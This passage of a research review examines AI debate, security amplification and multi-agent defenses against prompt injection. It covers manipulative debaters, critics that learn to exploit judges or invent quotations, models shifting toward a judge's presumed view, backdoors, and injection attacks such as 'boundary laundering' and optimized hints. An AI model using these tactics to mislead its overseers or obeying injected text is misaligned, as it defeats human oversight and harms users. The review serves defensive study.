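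The study's most important limit is that the opponent had no chance to expose the manipulation. To keep everything else the same, the researchers rewrote only the manipulating side's arguments and left the opponent's text as it was in the ordinary debate. The opponent still argued against the accusation but couldn't object to empty jargon or a faulty inference. The experiment therefore shows that hearing the other side of the case doesn't fully protect a judge from slanted rhetoric, but it didn't test what happens when the opponent points out the slant, which is the protection that debate is supposed to provide.

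The researchers also tried each manipulated debate on six models before showing it to people, and kept it only if at least one model moved toward the manipulating side and none moved away. This selection probably makes the effect larger than it would be for manipulative writing in general. But an attacker would also test arguments before using them, so it is a reasonable way to study an attack.

### Why both results can be true

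The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Carro and colleagues compared people's accuracy before and after a debate between two evenly matched sides. Liu and colleagues compared debates in which different sides had an unfair advantage, and didn't ask what people believed beforehand. A debate can make people more accurate overall and still leave them open to influence by the more manipulative side.

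Debate raised accuracy by about 10 points in the combined results, and manipulation shifted verdicts by 8.6 points. If these effects roughly add, manipulation by the dishonest side alone would cancel most of the gain from debate. If both sides used manipulation equally well, the shifts might cancel out and leave the gain intact. The effects may not add up this simply, since the tasks were so different.

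Those differences may also explain why the detective judges did so badly. They were right about 51% of the time, no better than guessing, whether or not the debate included manipulation. They knew only what the debaters told them about the stories, and the researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom earlier readers most often thought guilty. People judging a claim about supersonic flight could check it against what they remembered, and may have recognized Concorde once a debater mentioned it. An honest debater can appeal to what an overseer already knows about the subject.

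The judges' explanations fit this idea. Among judges in the detective study who explained their verdict, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Telling judges to look for such evidence might help, but some stories may have had better physical clues than others, which could also explain the gap.

### What debaters learn when they train against a judge

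The debaters in both studies worked from instructions. Training could make them more honest, if honesty is the easiest way to win, or it could make them better at exploiting the judge. Some evidence supports each possibility.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) gave an early reason for optimism. In its experiments, selecting debaters' arguments for persuasiveness made judges more accurate, because the side with the correct answer benefited more from the added persuasiveness. Selecting a single adviser's arguments the same way made judges less accurate. However, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, so debate also gave the judge new information. And picking the best of several arguments is much weaker optimization than a long training run.

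Kenton and colleagues did carry out a long training run, in which they added a critic to their mathematics experiment and trained the same model both to solve problems and to criticize the solutions. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling, and the solver no longer pretended to be the judge. Developers who can't check the answers can't tell when to stop training, so this stability could matter more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy.

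But Kenton and colleagues had to restrict the critic to get this result. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every time, because the judge favored longer ones. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. They think that without some such restriction, training through debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge. They also describe a parallel experiment by another team, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

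With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply undid much of the damage. This somewhat supports letting both sides answer, though the solver's replies became more aggressive and relied partly on emphasis and accusation.

Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues bears on whether the truth is easier to defend. They rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The same model could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones quite well, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge. An honest debater may therefore know the answer and still have trouble convincing the judge of it. They also summarize *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which found that untrained debate helped only when the critic was better than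 the judge at recognizing correct answers. Superhuman debaters would presumably meet that condition, but they might still fail to persuade a person.

Even without training, models adjust to the judge they expect. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let four models choose which side to argue on moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. When the models read a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with their usual view, they often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched without a description. All the judges were models, so the study doesn't show that siding with a judge's presumed opinions works on people.

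### The attack that these studies couldn't detect

An average shift of 8.6 points is much smaller than the effect of an attack that misleads an overseer nearly every time, but the detective study could easily have included such an attack without anyone noticing. It had 64 manipulated debates, with fewer than five judges each on average. If five people had judged each debate by tossing a coin, all five would have picked the manipulating side in about two of the 64, so a unanimous result isn't enough to distinguish a debate that could fool almost anyone from chance.

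Training would find a weakness in the judge, because it rewards whatever keeps winning and gives the debater many chances to try variations. Carro and colleagues (2026) similarly say that their results concern the average case, not the worst claims a debater could find. Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing whether training finds such weaknesses, since their debaters had a whole training run to learn those of one judge. But that judge was a model, and the subject was mathematics, where debaters can argue from a definite right answer.

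It would be hard to run the same experiment on a person. If training took a million verdicts and each took ten minutes, one judge working full time would need about 80 years. A model would therefore stand in for the judge during most of the training, and debaters would learn mostly to exploit that model. The danger to the person would depend on how many of those tricks also worked on people.

The detective study gives a small hint that some manipulations that work on models would also work on people. It used manipulations that had moved at least one of six models, and these moved people in the same direction. It didn't show people the ones that had failed on the models, so we can't tell how much the selection contributed to the effect.

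## Does splitting, hiding or randomizing an input make it harder to attack?

Debate protects a judge by adding an opponent. Security amplification instead relies on the claim that a group is harder to attack when no member reads the whole input and members randomly vary what they write. The closest evidence comes from mathematics and AI systems, and not all of it applies to people.

### A program that corrects its own mistakes

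In one area of computing, the claim is provably true. *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) showed how to get correct answers from a program that is wrong on some inputs, without finding out which ones.

The simplest version is for linear functions, where f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Suppose a program P should multiply a whole number from 0 to 99 by 7 and give the last two digits. It always gets 12 wrong and everything else right. An attacker who knows this will ask about 12. To defend against this, the user picks a random number r from the same range and computes

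P(x + r) − P(r)

keeping only the last two digits at each step. If r is 55, the program receives 67 and 55 and answers 69 and 85. The difference is −16, and adding 100 gives 84, which is indeed 7 × 12. The program receives the number 12 only if r happens to be 0 or 12, so the method fails 2% of the time.

The same reasoning covers every input and every linear function of this kind. If P is wrong on 1% of inputs, each of its two calls has a 1% chance of landing on a bad one, so a single try fails at most 2% of the time. With a new r for each try, a majority vote over 11 tries fails with a probability of at most

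Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(11−k) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸

or about 3 times in 100 million. A vote among 11 copies of an overseer is useless when they all read the same attack. Here the vote works because each try gives the program different numbers, and the attacker has no influence over them.

*A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains that the method requires a function to be random self-reducible, meaning that its value at any chosen input can be computed from its values at random inputs. Multiplication of integers, matrices or polynomials has this property. But the program must answer correctly on all the random pieces, so using more pieces raises the chance of failure. To multiply two numbers, the user splits each into two random parts and calls the program four times. If the program is wrong on one input in 16, all four calls are right at least three quarters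 of the time, which is enough for a majority vote over repeated runs.

No one knows how to disguise a question of human judgment in this way. To disguise the question of whether a lease is fair to the tenant, an overseer would need to replace it with several others that each looked like a random question about leases, then calculate the answer from the replies. If this were possible, an attack that affected only one question in a trillion would be almost harmless, even if the attacker knew which question it was. But we can't work out whether one lease is fair from whether other leases are. The subquestions in meta-execution help answer the original question, but they also depend on it, so the attacker keeps some influence over what overseers read.

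### Removing a weakness without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) extended this idea to trained models that someone has sabotaged. In one example, a tax authority buys a model to screen returns. The seller could add a backdoor, a hidden weakness that makes the model approve a fraudulent return if the address is written in a certain way. Earlier work showed that an attacker can plant backdoors that nobody can detect without breaking standard encryption.

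Goldwasser and colleagues compare their solution to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. In 2016, Christiano similarly hoped to protect overseers from weaknesses that nobody in the group had discovered.

Their simplest method is for models that predict a number from n measurements, when the true answer is close to a linear function of those measurements. The defender picks two random points on a line with the attacker's input, chosen so that each one alone looks like an ordinary random input. The model is probably right about both, so the defender can extend a straight line through its two answers to estimate the answer for the attacker's input. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median estimate.

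The number of repetitions doesn't depend on n, the number of measurements, but small errors in the model's answers grow as the defender extends the line. To guarantee a prediction within δ, the basic method needs a model usually accurate to within δ/(20n). With 100 measurements, predicting a house price to within $1,000 would require a model usually accurate to within 50 cents. Goldwasser and colleagues can reduce this growth if the noise in the true answers isn't malicious.

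The guarantee requires no trust in the model, since the defender can check its average accuracy on random examples. But the true answers must follow a simple pattern, such as a linear function or a polynomial. A person could replace the model, but we don't know of any such pattern in good judgments about leases or research plans. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee would also hold for broader patterns, which are common in real data.

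Their paper also helps explain why rewording a question may not be enough. Randomized smoothing, an established defense, asks a model about many inputs close to the original and combines the answers. It fails against a backdoor that affects all the nearby inputs, and an attacker can plant such a backdoor without noticeably reducing the model's average accuracy. Christiano's suggestion to ask an overseer about random variations of a question fails in the same way when the overseer's bias affects every variation.

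### Splitting tasks among people and models

Researchers can test splitting on ordinary tasks even without a proof. Ought tried this with people in the late 2010s and called it factored cognition. People are awkward substitutes for the copies in HCH. For example, a worker with 15 minutes gets extra time to think while waiting for the answer to a subquestion. Ought preferred to have another worker take over once the answer arrived, using the first worker's notes, although this loses anything the first worker didn't write down. Its plans were mainly about what a group could accomplish, though it thought meta-execution might also protect workers from harmful inputs.

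Splitting a task can greatly improve a language model's accuracy. In *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026), asking a model with about half a billion parameters a smaller question raised its accuracy from 5% to 91% on one task and from 0% to 85% on another. The model had failed the original tasks mainly because it couldn't put together a valid command, and the surrounding software handled that part after the split. Another task, naming a shape from a description of its features, couldn't be split, and accuracy still ranged from 67% for the smallest model to 100% for two of the most capable. Dai expected a group to lose this kind of skill because nobody knows how to break it into steps.

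Models can also do worse when given several tasks at once. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) combined tasks that models had solved in three out of three attempts when each was given separately. Accuracy fell on nearly every set of tasks, and the two exceptions needed little reasoning. Giving each task to a separate copy of the model should avoid this loss, but these tasks were already independent. A group of overseers must split a single question without losing what connects its parts, which is harder.

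In *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), one model divided mathematics problems into steps and another carried them out. Using a better model to carry out the steps improved accuracy much more than using a better model to divide the problems. A skilled overseer at the top of a tree may therefore not make up for restricted overseers below.

Nobody was trying to mislead the models in these comparisons, so they measure accuracy but not security. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) did include an attacker. They took 97 tasks involving email, banking, travel and office chat, and divided the tools for each type of task among two to four specialist agents, which were instructed by a coordinating agent. Splitting the work this way did not reduce task completion on average. Five models completed 71.0% of tasks as single agents and 71.7% as groups.

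The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads while doing something else. With no other defense, groups built from GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's instructions in 36.1% of 949 trials, and those built from Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 24.6%. Groups built from GPT-5.5 never did, though stronger attacks might have succeeded. The study doesn't give attack success rates for single agents on the same tasks, so we can't tell whether splitting helped. Splitting wasn't enough to protect the groups built from the two weaker models, whose specialists could still read the attacker's text in full.

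### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

CaMeL, a design from 2025, hides untrusted text from the part of the system that decides what to do. One language model, the planner, reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. Suppose a user asks the system to send a colleague a summary of some meeting notes. The planner writes a program that fetches the notes, has the second model summarize them and emails the result. The planner never sees the notes, so an instruction hidden in them can't add another email to the plan.

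This resembles meta-execution, because the planner refers to the notes by a label, as an overseer uses a pointer. But CaMeL's software never shows the planner what the label refers to, whereas an overseer can choose to follow a pointer. The software also tracks where each piece of data came from and can block actions such as sending private data to the wrong person. However, CaMeL lets its second model read the whole text, which meta-execution would split among many overseers.

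CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, which means that the system can take only actions that appear in a plan made from trusted information. This guarantee depends on the software that runs the plan, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that some features of Python, the language CaMeL uses, make it hard to give strong guarantees about the flow of information.

Even when the software works perfectly, the attacker can influence which of the planned actions happens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering, and gives the example of a fake button that deceives the model reading a computer screen. This is a serious limitation for human oversight, because an overseer's main job is to choose between approval and rejection, and CaMeL doesn't protect that choice. Suppose the plan is to approve a bridge if the engineer's report shows that it is safe and to reject it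 otherwise. A misleading report can't make the system take any other action, but it can still get an unsafe bridge approved.

Hiding text can still reduce how much people have to read. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a basic agent asked for human approval 1.5 to 2.6 times as often as agents that tracked untrusted data and enforced strict security rules, when both completed the same share of tasks. Fewer approvals give an attacker fewer opportunities, although the remaining requests may be the hardest to judge.

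### When secure agents pass on an attack

A group of agents can be insecure even if each of them uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a group made up of a coordinator, an agent that read a database, and an agent that sent messages. A user asked the group to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database to email the applications to an outside address.

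The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted and kept to their plans. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and sent the extra email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They also prove that if agents in such a tree can pass on what they learn in ordinary requests, and any tool returns untrusted text, then some user request will let that text change the group's plan.

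The proposed remedy splits every message into two parts. The receiving agent's planner reads the part that contains instructions but can't see the part that contains data. Software blocks any instruction that depends on what a tool returned. The average attack success rate across the five models was 12.9% with no defense, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and zero with two-part messages. All the attacks that succeeded against separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering.

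The protection made the agents less useful. On another set of 112 workplace tasks, using CaMeL separately reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and two-part messages reduced it by a further 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. More capable models therefore seem to cope better with not seeing the data, though we can't assume the same of more capable people.

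Meta-execution doesn't follow the rule that makes the two-part system secure. In the shop assistant example, overseers read their colleagues' descriptions of the customer's words, and these descriptions influence what they do next. Christiano relies on overseers to write the descriptions carefully, but the rule forbids such descriptions altogether. A group of people could follow this rule, and text couldn't corrupt anyone it never reached. But the overseers making the plan would have to decide what to do about every possible message before learning anything about the real one.

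### Passing on only a short hint

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, tried a compromise closer to Christiano's low-bandwidth overseer. One agent reads the untrusted text but can't act on it. It sends hints of at most 100 or 200 characters to a second agent, which can act but sees nothing else from that text. The first agent also sees what the second has done so far, so it can send only the information needed for the next step. A separate check blocks suspicious hints.

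The table shows results for fixing software bugs, where the attacker wrote part of the bug report, and for the office and travel tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues based their own tasks on.

| Task | Design | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | No defense | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Fixing bugs | No communication | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixing bugs | Short hints | 62.5% | 0.0% |
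| Office and travel | No defense | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| Office and travel | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Office and travel | Short hints | 62.9% | 0.1% |

(Hu and colleagues allowed CaMeL fewer retries than usual to save computing costs. Its designers had reported a completion rate of about 35%.)

A short hint recovered all of the lost performance on bug fixing, an encouraging sign that small messages need not discard too much. But the agent that wrote the hints had read the whole bug report, and the agent that acted on them could examine the code. If every overseer sees only small pieces, none of them can write such a well-informed hint.

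Hu and colleagues then designed an attack specifically for this system. They used an automated search to find persuasive hints and added text to the bug report that told the first agent to copy them. In a separate test, the first agent copied such hints every time. The full attack succeeded on 11 of 232 tasks, or 4.7%. When the researchers repeated those 11 tasks five times each, none of the attacks worked again. The successes seem to have been partly random, so voting could help. But defenses often weaken against attackers who adapt to them, and a longer search might find a hint that works reliably.

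Longer hints made the agents more useful but also easier to attack, a conflict Dai and Christiano also discussed for human overseers. There is no formal guarantee at any length. A hint of 100 characters is about 17 words, or roughly 100 bits at 6 bits a word. Christiano felt it was unsafe to let a person read inputs from a set that large, and an agent may receive many hints during one task. The low attack rate shows that recent models resist short attacks of the kinds tested, but we can't infer from it what 17 carefully chosen words could do to a person.

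### Does thinking for longer help?

An amplified group spends far more time on a question than one overseer would. If extra thought alone made attacks harder, the group might gain some security even without hiding anything. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether extra thought has this effect on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, early models that reason before answering. They did not train the models specifically against the attacks.

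When the task had one clearly correct response, more reasoning usually pushed the attacker's success rate toward zero. This happened in tests that added misleading text to arithmetic problems, and in most tests where a web page contained hidden instructions. Sometimes a little extra reasoning helped the attacker at first, apparently because the model needed it to follow the attacker's instructions.

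Forty people also tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. The attackers' work therefore doubled over the whole range but didn't rise steadily. This is a much weaker effect than Christiano wants, which is for every round of amplification to multiply the attacker's work.

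Reasoning helped less when the rules were ambiguous. An attacker could often reword a harmful request so that it no longer clearly broke a rule, and the model would answer no matter how long it thought. Zaremba and colleagues compare their models to judges who apply a law someone else wrote. They mostly studied cases where the law was clear, but human overseers will often have to decide cases where it isn't.

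*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar benefits in 12 smaller, openly available models. For example, QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions when allowed 100 tokens (words or parts of words) for reasoning, and about 75% when allowed 16,000. Longer reasoning again did little against directly harmful requests.

The result reversed when Wu and colleagues counted harmful text in the reasoning itself as a failure. One model's success rate against injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. If every token has at least a probability p of being harmful, whatever came before it, then the chance of at least one harmful token among L is at least

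1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

A model's private reasoning may do no damage if its final answer is sound. But overseers in an amplified group read one another's intermediate messages, so each extra message is another chance for one of them to encounter something harmful. Hiding each message from most of the group would reduce this risk, and so would starting with overseers who are hard to corrupt.

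*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most when a model was already fairly hard to attack, and that training on attacked examples increased the benefit. This is another reason to start with a robust system, as Christiano's proposal already requires.

These experiments don't show how much extra time would protect a person. People with unlimited time resisted most of the altered photographs that had misled them at a glance, but 20 minutes of online research didn't make people more accurate than simply trusting GPT-4. More time probably helps when a careful reader can see the mistake, and helps much less when the reader shares the false assumption behind it. Attackers may also try to make overseers decide too quickly. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack, and suggested monitoring for unusually short reasoning.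 Developers could similarly require overseers to spend a minimum time on important decisions.
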